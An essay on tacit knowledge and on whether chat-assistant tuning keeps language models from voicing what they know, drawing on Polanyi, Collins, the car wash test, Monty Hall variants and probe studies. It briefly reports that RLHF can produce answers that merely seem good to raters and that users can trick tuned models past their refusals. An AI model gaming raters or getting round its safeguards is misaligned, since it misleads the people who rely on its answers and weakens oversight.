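# How chat-assistant tuning can deepen language models' weakness at tacit knowledge

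## What tacit knowledge is and how a chat assistant is trained

Someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* asked the models in early 2026 whether to walk or drive, and 42 recommended walking.

Drivers know that the car has to go too, though probably few have ever said so or read it. Philosophers and sociologists call this general kind of knowledge *tacit*. It shows in what a person does or judges, but the person cannot fully put it into words. *Explicit* knowledge is what people state, or can readily state, in words or symbols. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from written text, so unwritten knowledge is an obvious place for them to go wrong. Developers then train these text predictors further to make them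 helpful and harmless assistants, and that training may cause some of their errors.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on later uses of the idea, quotes the opening remark of his book *The Tacit Dimension*, that "we can know more than we can tell". It also repeats his example that people can pick out a face they know from a million others, but usually cannot tell how they do it. Polanyi (1962) had already developed this example in *Tacit Knowing*. He pointed out that any description of a face will fit millions of other people, yet an acquaintance could tell the right person from all of them at a glance. The British police at the time kept a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness,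 but even that likeness served only as one clue among several.

Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole while relying on many small muscular adjustments, which the cyclist knows only through what they contribute to the ride. Polanyi called knowledge of the whole *focal* and knowledge of the contributing parts *subsidiary*. A skill is hard to put into words both because it has many parts to list and because attending to those parts for their own sake spoils the performance. A cyclist can ride well even with an entirely wrong theory of balance.

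Cyclists can ride before anyone studies how they do it, though Polanyi granted that a motion study might discover the adjustments they make. He also granted that people teach each other to ride, but this works only because the pupil makes an effort to discover for himself something the teacher could not tell him. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks, and Polanyi thought this knowledge useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside. A language model is trained on far more of these textbooks than any student reads, but it has no bedside experience.

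The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite them, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how is not reducible to a stock of known truths.

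Some philosophers, called "intellectualists", reject this and hold that know-how is knowledge of facts after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives their reply using the example of a person leaving a room, who turns the doorknob knowing that this opens the door, but without first contemplating any proposition. If people can use facts that automatically, Ryle's regress never starts. Swimming is harder for intellectualists to explain. An instructor can point at a swimmer and truly say that this is a way in which you could swim too, and you could believe it and still be unable to swim. Many intellectualists answer that someone who can swim knows this fact in a special practical form, but their critics find the idea of such a form obscure. Still, both camps can agree that hearing or reading the true sentence is not enough to give someone the skill.

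In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved rather like Ryle's chess player. It wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking.

### Collins's three kinds

Knowing how to recognise a familiar face and knowing that the car must be at the car wash seem to be tacit in different ways. Hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a face, but any driver can say where the car must be once somebody asks. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins addresses this difference by dividing tacit knowledge according to what keeps people from making it explicit.

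*Relational* tacit knowledge stays tacit for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". His best-known case is the TEA laser, a new design that British laboratories were trying to copy in the 1970s. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts that he visited six of the seven laboratories and found that no scientist had got a laser working from written sources alone; everyone who succeeded had obtained something crucial from personal contact. The inductance of the top lead mattered, for example, and builders who copied an existing machine made the lead suitably short without knowing why. The essay objects that this can hardly count as tacit *knowledge*, since apparently nobody knew anything about the lead and the right length was just a by-product of copying. The objection seems fair,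 and it makes language models harder to judge, because they can also reproduce a successful pattern without any sensitivity to what makes it succeed.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge sits in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Science can sometimes put this knowledge into words. According to Polanyi's formula, a rider who is tipping over by an angle α at speed *v* must steer toward the tilt, along a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/α. No human can ride by working this out, though Collins thinks a robot with much faster reactions might. So somatic knowledge can be written down without giving the reader the skill.

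*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding in traffic also requires knowing what other road users expect and will tolerate. Language is Collins's other main example. In a passage that the economics blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes, he says that individuals can only "borrow" such knowledge, because no individual decides how the language will change. He considers relational and somatic knowledge explicable in principle, but collective knowledge inexplicable "as far as we can foresee".

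Collective tacit knowledge has drawn the most criticism. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* argues that Collins's case shares a fault with an older philosophical tradition, which mistook claims about what is logically necessary for factual claims about groups. It proposes a social account of how people come to understand and interpret one another, without assuming that a group possesses the knowledge collectively. On either view, people learn it in the company of others, which a system trained on text lacks.

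Most real abilities mix the three kinds of tacit knowledge. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, for example, but Collins says that judging how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. Knowing that the car must be at the car wash seems mostly relational, the kind that is easiest to explain. People leave it unsaid because everyone they talk to already knows it.

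Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that conversation cannot teach anyone a practice but can give them a full understanding of it. Their leading case is Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth and completely fluent in speech. They concede that Sacks was writing for another purpose and that his account is weak evidence. But if something like their view holds, understanding a practice does not require a body, so never having driven a car does not explain a model's advice to leave it at home. However, the conversation they mean is immersion in the talk of a living community, which is much more than its written record. Collins and Thorne (2026) describe in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* how far the record can lag behind, since people make some of a science's tacit knowledge explicit as it develops, but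 never all of it.

Whether a machine can have tacit knowledge is a separate dispute, which *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces to Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 argument that rules cannot capture know-how. Collins would not say that machines have knowledge, because they do not share human social life. Budding, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which roughly requires internal structure that can be described as representing a fact or rule and that plays the same causal role wherever the rule applies. Davies himself denied that neural networks have tacit knowledge in this sense. The claim about assistant training does not depend on settling this dispute, because it concerns whether a model's answers take account of what a practised person would consider, which anyone can check without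 deciding whether the model's internal states count as knowledge.

### From predicting text to answering users

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how developers made chat assistants around 2022 and 2023, and the outline still holds. They start by training a neural network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. This produces a *base model*, which has learned grammar, facts and a great deal about how people write, but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3 might continue with "(2 points)", because questions like that often appear in exam papers.

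*Instruction tuning* comes next. Developers collect example requests, each paired with a good answer written by a person or a stronger model, and train the base model to predict those answers. This is still next-word prediction, but on a far smaller and more selective body of text. The examples can contain only what their writers think to include, and a model that learns by imitating them also picks up the writers' mistakes.

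Writing a good answer takes much more work than comparing two, so developers have the model produce two responses to the same request and ask a person which is better. They give these raters written instructions, usually to judge the responses on *helpfulness*, which means doing what the user needs, and *harmlessness*, which includes avoiding biased language and refusing dangerous requests. In some versions, another language model compares the responses, also following written instructions.

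People can't rate every response a model will produce, and no one knows how to program "helpful and harmless" as a formula, so developers use the collected ratings to train a second network, the *reward model*, to score any response by estimating how raters would judge it. In *preference tuning*, the chat model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. When the ratings come from people, the whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). CSET warns that RLHF can produce answers that merely seem good to the raters.

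CSET compares the rater to a person who can tell a good dancer from a bad one without being able to dance. This is close to Polanyi's example of the face, and it suggests that ratings might give a model some tacit knowledge that no written example would have supplied. How much they give presumably depends on whether the raters notice what matters. A rater who reads a fluent paragraph on the health benefits of a short walk, and doesn't think about the car, will teach the reward model to give high scores to fluent paragraphs about walking.

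Current models also get reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The reward on these tasks doesn't depend on a rater's taste. This training often teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, which could well help when the answer depends on a condition nobody has stated.

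### The claim and the evidence it needs

The argument consists of three claims: some human knowledge never reaches a language model, some reaches it but does not come out in its answers, and training the model to be an assistant can make either problem worse. A person could accept any of these while doubting the rest. For example, models might miss much of what drivers know, while assistant training has nothing to do with it or even helps.

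It is also more plausible that tuning keeps knowledge out of a model's answers than that it makes the model know less. Tuning might keep knowledge out in at least two ways, by narrowing the range of answers a model gives and by fixing a stable character, the assistant, who gives them. Making a model know less would mean losing some of what the base model had learned. CSET notes that users can trick tuned models into giving forbidden answers, and that a little further training can undo the tuning. It concludes that tuning leaves harmful capabilities in place and mostly stops models from expressing them. This may not hold for everyday practical knowledge, which nobody is trying to suppress, but it would be surprising if tuning were better at erasing knowledge it was not aimed at.

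We can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the knowledge is missing or just unexpressed. Psychologists have had the same problem with people. Polanyi describes an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when one of these syllables appeared, but they misidentified them when questioned. Someone relying only on their answers would have concluded that they had learned nothing.

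To show that a model has knowledge it does not express, a researcher needs evidence beyond the model's ordinary answer. *The Model Says Walk (2026)* examines the probabilities a model gives to "walk" and "drive" as well as which word it outputs. Other researchers look for traces of the knowledge in the model's internal states, or change the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly from a bare prompt, but did so 85% of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation, task, action and result in turn. That framework doesn't mention cars, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed to answer. Success with a prompt that mentions where the car is parked would be weaker evidence, because the prompt might supply the missing fact rather than elicit it. Even Jo's result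 leaves open whether the model already knew the answer or worked it out on the spot from other things it knew.

It is harder to show that a model lacks a piece of knowledge than to show that the model has it. One success on a fair test shows that the model had the knowledge, but a failure may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong test. Repeated failures make it more likely that the knowledge is absent, but they can't prove it. The evidence is stronger if the failures persist when researchers vary the prompts, measure the model's output probabilities and examine its internal states, and if there is an independent reason to think that the training text left the knowledge out.

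Neither sort of evidence shows what tuning did. That requires comparing a chat model with the base model it came from, which is difficult for two reasons. First, a base model that continues the car wash question with "(2 points)" may still be able to answer it, so a researcher has to question it in a way that does not put it at a disadvantage. Second, the chat model has usually been through instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Unless the developer has released intermediate versions, comparing the base and chat models does not reveal which of these stages produced a difference.

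## What written text does not teach a model

People leave some knowledge out of their writing because every reader already has it. They also pass on a good deal of knowledge by talking and working together, which they write down late or never. A model trained on text therefore has gaps before assistant tuning begins, so tuning cannot have caused them, though it might fill some of them.

### The obvious goes unreported

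Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) described it as a problem for programs that collected general knowledge from text and assumed that frequent claims were probably true. One such program, Knext, extracted almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States that year motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million.

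Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People will mention that a man has one leg, for example, but not that he has two. They also write about whatever interests them, which is why murder comes up so often in text. Some knowledge is so basic that people hardly ever write it down, including most of what the car wash question requires. Examples are that an object can't be in two places at once and that going somewhere changes where you are.

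Text contains hints about some of what it leaves unsaid. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the writer expected it to break. A program that counts explicit claims will miss these hints, but a network trained to predict every word might well pick them up. There is some evidence that large networks do. *The World of an Octopus*, a 2021 study of colour words, found that people mention colour less often for objects that have only one typical colour, and that small language models amplified this bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) asked much larger models, such as GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects and concluded that size alone can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. People who have to rely on language face the same problem. *Event knowledge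 in large language models* (2022) notes that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the poor information in what sighted people say.

Frequency in text is sometimes a good guide to the world. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used OLMo, a family of models whose full training text is public, and counted how often 2,000 people, places, products and other entities appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models' judgements of each entity's popularity depended mainly on these counts, which also agreed closely with the number of people who looked the entities up on Wikipedia. People write about famous things, so frequency in text is a much better guide to fame than to something like breathing, which everyone does but few people write about.

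*Express Your Doubts* (2025) warns against reading the probability a model gives to a sentence as the probability of the event it describes. The two would match only if the training text reported events accurately and in proportion to how often they happen. The paper recommends asking the model to state its estimate instead. This makes sense because somebody has probably written down the accident rate for motorcycles, even if more is written about plane crashes. Further training does not necessarily make a model less dependent on frequency. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one statement follows from another, and found that they made more mistakes when word frequencies pointed away from the right answer. Models given extra training on that task relied on frequency even more, though this was training on one narrow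 task, not assistant training.

### What people write when somebody asks

Some of the best recent measurements of reporting bias come from image captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examined the captions from which models learn to connect images with language. Someone who posts a photograph of a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people standing behind the field. The researchers searched several caption collections for words about position, number, negation and time, then checked samples by hand to see how many actually described the picture. In LAION, a collection of some two billion captions from the web, only about 0.1% described where things were in relation to each other, while 3.2% contained the word "black".

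Models trained on LAION did badly at what the captions leave out. They scored between 26% and 31% when choosing whether one object was on, under, to the left of or to the right of another, and guessing would score 25%. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 models that varied in size and amount of training data, and found that scale did not help with position or time and helped only slowly with counting. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help either, so leaving out these details is not just a habit of English speakers.

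Larger models still got better at colours, which the researchers explain by saying that colours are easy to carry over from one object to another. Black shoes and a black horse look much the same colour, but a picture taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam. Some commercial models from 2024 also did far better than the LAION models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on position, although the best score on negation was only 65%, against 100% for people. The developers of these commercial models have not disclosed the training data, so it is unclear whether the models overcame the bias or learned from data that had less of it.

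The researchers tested whether people could supply the missing information by paying them to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used caption collection, 2% of captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. People knew these things and could easily put them into words but had seen no reason to, which makes this relational tacit knowledge in Collins's terms.

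The example answers for instruction tuning are also written to order, so in principle they could supply a lot of this knowledge. In a small test of a similar approach, the researchers trained an existing model on about 26,000 more examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. Having a stronger model write the examples instead of people is riskier. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated much of the training data for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. About 12% of that data contained counting words, but the researchers estimated that only half of those examples correctly counted something visible in the picture.

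### Knowledge that stays in conversation

Nobody could have asked for some kinds of knowledge in advance, because the people who have it pick it up from each other as they go. Collins and Thorne take their main example from gravitational-wave physics, a field in which Collins spent 45 years as an observer. He sent a few of its physicists a paper which argued that their standard detectors, in which light travels through a vacuum, could not do the job. The author was a physics professor, and one recipient praised the presentation: "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." They still decided not to study it further. Collins asked them why, and drew up eight reasons from their answers and his own knowledge of the field:

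1. Their training had taught them to look elsewhere (Collins added this one himself).
2. Something about the style was wrong.
3. They did not know the journal.
4. They did not know the author.
5. They had not seen this article before, or anything like it from him.
6. He had achieved little in science.
7. The same few people seemed to write for the journal and cite each other.
8. It looked like a typical crank attack on relativity, and physicists had stopped taking those seriously.

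Collins and Thorne think that only the seventh judgement could be turned into a formal test, perhaps an index of self-citation. Even then, nobody would know where to set the limit, and their own paper cites Collins so often that it might fail. They call all the other judgements tacit. This seems too strong, since "I have never heard of him" is an explicit reason, though the physicists would struggle to spell out when it is a *good* one. Most readers have never heard of most authors, and a physicist's ignorance of a name is informative only because years of meetings and corridor talk have taught that physicist who is who. A model has not been to any meetings, and its training text may well include the fringe journals, which look just like the others.

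A model might still reach the same verdict because few papers discuss such ideas, but a rule that dismissed whatever was rare in the literature would also dismiss every new idea. The physicists knew of this danger, and one of them mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". The argument is convincing about what models have access to, but Collins and Thorne did not test it by giving the fringe paper to a model. They did ask a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model's answer was no, as expected, because scientists have debated the question thoroughly in print.

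The TEA laser shows how unwritten knowledge gets into print. It needed a short top lead to a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Builders who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. Those in contact with a successful group copied its design, mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, without knowing why the short lead mattered. People generally came to understand and describe the difference in terms of inductance only later, and today's models can read that explanation. But by the time one piece of know-how is in print, scientists have developed more that is not, so Collins and Thorne expect models always to be behind at the research front.

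They think models may soon learn from speech as well, but it would have to be the right speech. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, and a model that learned from conversation everywhere would have no such filter. Even a model placed among gravitational-wave physicists would have missed the general apprenticeship in physics that comes first.

It is also unclear whether good written advice can replace being shown how to do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked on a set of biology tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. All had the internet, and half also had leading chat models from mid-2025. Very few people in either group completed the core tasks, and the difference between the groups was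 not significant. Those with models tended to get further through the steps, and with so few completions the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to pick up by watching.

Models made a much bigger difference on written and computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to them raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Tacit knowledge may not explain the whole contrast. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models sometimes got written details wrong, so participants did not always have good advice to follow. Participants with and without models also did much better than expected at one task that the researchers had thought would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

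### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also ran their own experiment, using a puzzle named after the game-show host Monty Hall. One of three doors hides a car, and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. The contestant should switch, because door A still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, so the remaining door has a 2/3 chance.

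In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, so the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT gave the standard answer anyway, but about a year later it got this version right. Collins and Thorne suppose that ChatGPT had learned from online discussion of Fraser's puzzle, or that its developers had added the answer. They have no direct evidence for either explanation, and one of their own trials counts against both. Collins made up a version in which the doors were solid but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. It seems unlikely that anyone had written about that version before, and Collins and Thorne admit that ChatGPT's success remains a puzzle.

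In late April 2025, 20 chat models were given a new problem in which a few survivors of an apocalypse play the Monty Hall game. The contestant chooses box A, and the host opens box C to show a goat. All 20 models said the contestant should switch boxes. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, some only to say that it made no difference. Claude brought up the survivors' limited resources but still concluded that "the math remains the same".

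The researchers explained the original puzzle to a group of people and then asked them the same question. All ten people whose replies they used considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car, since it provides milk and meat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A instead of switching, because box A holds a goat with probability 2/3. One person suggested taking box C, where the goat was in plain view, which would guarantee a goat if the rules allow it.

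The test was small, and Collins and Thorne left out four of the fourteen human replies. Two gave no explanation, and the other two disputed the original puzzle. One of the four was a bare "yes", the same answer the models gave, so the exclusions make the humans look slightly better. Even if all four count as failures, ten of the fourteen people took the goat into account and none of the twenty models did. The situation may have helped the people, because most people will look for a catch when a researcher explains a famous puzzle and then asks about a strange version of it.

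The question also doesn't specify which prize the survivors want, so advising them to change is defensible, but the models failed to point out this ambiguity. Because all of them were chat models, with no base models for comparison, the result can't show whether tuning made this failure more or less likely.

It also does not show that the training text lacked anything. Many stories describe life after an apocalypse, and most of these models could probably have explained why a goat is more useful than a car once the petrol runs out, though Collins and Thorne do not report asking them. If the models could have explained this, the puzzle's familiar wording is an obvious possible reason their answers left it out.

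### Too much text on the old question

Collins and Thorne themselves describe how this could happen. When people have written a lot about a problem, a model gives the standard answer even if a small change has made that answer absurd. They call this *overshadowing* and borrow two examples from Nikhil Anand, who gave GPT-4o altered versions of famous problems. When asked about a dead cat placed in a box with a radioactive isotope, it gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive, as in Schrödinger's thought experiment. When asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that held both, it described several trips. Collins and Thorne accept that overshadowing could also explain the apocalypse answers.

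Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested this more systematically. They took 97 well-known puzzles and changed each one as little as possible to make it trivial. In one original, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some ingenuity. The trivial version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which all turn maroon if each purple one meets a different yellow one. GPT-4o solved 75% of the original puzzles and only 20% of the trivial ones.

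The researchers also rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting, so that the chameleons became football fans who change teams. The logic was the same, but every model did better. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52% and OpenAI's o3 from 75% to 80%. So the models could do at least some of the reasoning, but the resemblance to a famous puzzle hindered them. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found a similar difference between models and people with questions that sound like riddles but need a literal answer. It leaves open whether further training could fix the problem.

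Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the apocalypse question on newer models. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would learn the answer from discussion of their paper, so a correct answer would now be hard to interpret. But in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave more recent models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, another version of the Monty Hall problem. In this one, the contestant wants one of the two sheep instead of the car, because its billionaire owner will pay a great deal to get it back. The contestant can recognise this sheep but the host can't. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens one of the others, choosing at random if both hide sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

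In this version of the Monty Hall problem, the contestant wants the valuable sheep and should stay with the chosen door after the host reveals the ordinary sheep. If the valuable sheep is behind the chosen door, the host always reveals the ordinary one. If the car is there, the host reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. The valuable sheep is therefore twice as likely as the car to be behind the chosen door, and staying wins it with probability 2/3. Several models answered that the contestant should switch, even though the question included which prize the contestant wanted. Across 20 counterintuitive problems, the models averaged 59%, compared with 96% on textbook exercises, and they generally did better when they reasoned step by step before answering.

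Collins and Thorne make the wider claim that models fail when people ask new kinds of questions that the written record doesn't cover. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Avena and colleagues cite the paper on this result as an example of progress in advanced mathematics. Collins and Thorne do allow an exception for "hypernormal" sciences, where experts agree so completely on methods that progress is a matter of solving predefined puzzles. But if mathematics falls under that exception, then novelty alone doesn't explain why models fail.

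### Putting judgement in by hand

If Collins and Thorne are right about why models improve, assistant training is part of the remedy. They think models get better when people write more about a problem or when developers correct the model directly. They call direct correction alignment, and describe it as putting human judgement in "by hand". For example, if old claims that vaccines cause autism are still prominent in the training text, developers can override them. People could also use alignment to teach a model things they have only ever said aloud. A rater who prefers the answer that mentions the goat would be doing this in a small way.

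It is unclear how much of this developers do. Collins and Thorne say that they can only guess at the more detailed adjustments, and they cite no developer who corrected a Monty Hall answer. Hand correction also does not explain all of the progress. In tests by Malek and colleagues, the gap between the famous puzzles and their trivial versions was 62 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13 for o3, which reasons at length before it answers. The researchers wrote the trivial versions themselves, so it is unlikely that anyone had put in the answers beforehand. Some more general ability had improved, plausibly because of training in step-by-step reasoning, though the two models differ in many other ways.

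Corrections by hand can also introduce mistakes. Collins and Thorne compare alignment to Orwell's Ministry of Truth, and worry that political pressure could change what models say about vaccines. A more ordinary problem is that people correct only what they think of. In the captioning experiment by Kamath and colleagues, one set of instructions asked for the number of objects and their positions. Out of every hundred captions, the number with counts rose from 23 to 38, and the number with positions rose from 8 to 17. Only three mentioned anything missing from the picture, and none mentioned what had happened before or would happen next.

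## What a model knows but does not say

*Hidden knowledge* is knowledge that researchers can detect in a model's internal states or probabilities but that does not appear in its answers. It does not have to be tacit in Polanyi's sense, because a model can also fail to produce a fact that is easy to put into words, such as which company built a certain bus. Most of the research concerns facts like this because they are easy to check, but in principle the same methods would work for practical knowledge.

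### Ranking the possible answers

A single answer is a poor guide to what a model has learned, because it can change with the wording of the question or just by chance. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead scored a large set of possible answers to each question. They paired every right answer with every wrong one, gave each answer a number, and counted how often the right answer got the higher number:

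K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

A K of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, while random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the study used only one phrasing per question to reduce computation.

K depends on how the answers are scored. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Another is the probability that the model responds "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct. The *internal* score comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates whether the answer is right from the numbers in one layer of the network after the model has processed the question and answer. The researchers trained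 the probe on separate questions. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score, though they could only try a few external scores.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. These are the scores from Google's Gemma 2 9B (the 9B means nine billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) for the right answer and three wrong ones:

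| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **0/3** | **2/3** | **3/3** |

When the answers are ranked by how likely the model is to write them, "Volvo Buses" comes last, slightly below the carmaker Stellantis, and wins none of its three pairs. The model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. When the model has to check the answers, "Volvo Buses" scores above BMW and Stellantis but ties with BMW Group, and a tie doesn't count as a win. The probe ranks it first. The original calculation also included "Volvo", which counted as correct, and "BMW engines", making eight pairs. The three methods scored 3/8, 5/8 and 1, in the order given here.

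The study tested three chat models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. K from the probe was on average 40% higher than K from the best external score, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. K was always higher when answers were scored by asking the model to check them than when they were scored by the model's probability of writing them. So the models could recognise some right answers that they were unlikely to produce.

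For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter criteria, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. This limits the gain from sampling many answers and picking the best. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and picking the probe's top-ranked answer from the 1,000 raised this only to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to any set that lacked it, the top-ranked answer was right 32.0% of the time.

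### Choosing the wrong option

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) found that on some tests, models choose the right option much less often than a probe can identify it from their internal states. They trained two probes on the same internal states, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the model's choice. The two probes would agree if the model always chose the option the first probe identified. Because the models only had to pick from a list, the shortfall suggests that producing the answer is not their only difficulty.

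On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option 56.7% of the time, while a probe of its internal state identified the right option 76.3% of the time. On questions about age stereotypes, the figures were about 60% and 89%. On ordinary tests of science and medicine, they were almost the same. Shifting the model's internal state so that its signal for the coming choice matched its signal for the right answer narrowed the gap.

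About half of the stereotype questions don't contain enough information to answer, and the correct option for these is "undetermined". Llama chose it far less often than that, and Park and colleagues suspect that models tend to give a definite answer even when they should abstain. If so, this tendency is keeping the model from using something it has learned, as the claim about assistant training would predict. But the probe was trained on the test's own answer key, so it may simply have learned that "undetermined" is often right in this test, which the model was never told. The signals the probes found did partly carry over to other tasks that need similar skills, so this is probably not the full explanation.

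### How much is really hidden?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave a very small chat model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from a set of premises. The model answered YES every time, but a probe could separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones, scoring 0.96 on a measure that, like K, gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

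The researchers then looked at the model's *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of YES to the probability of NO. The model answers YES when the log-odds are above zero and NO when they are below. Without a probe, the log-odds scored 0.89. They tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but they were above zero for both, so the model answered YES to every conclusion.

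Moving the pass mark by a fixed amount, which the researchers worked out from other problems, raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly because they shifted the log-odds by about the right amount. In a larger, eight-billion-parameter model from the same family, the probe was only 0.008 better than the log-odds.

A misplaced pass mark cannot explain the results in *Inside-Out*, however. K depends only on the order of the answers, which moving the pass mark does not change, and the probe still did better than the probability of "True". The two studies also set very different tasks, and checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt may be easier for a model than recalling who made a bus.

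Villuri and colleagues also found that when a model wrote its own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted whether they were correct at least as well as a probe did. So probes, in this study and others, may partly be picking up clues in how an answer is written. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, which removes some of these clues but perhaps not all.

The same comparison can also show that knowledge is missing. In another task, an ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. For long paths, the log-odds scored only 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which suggests the model had not computed the ant's position.

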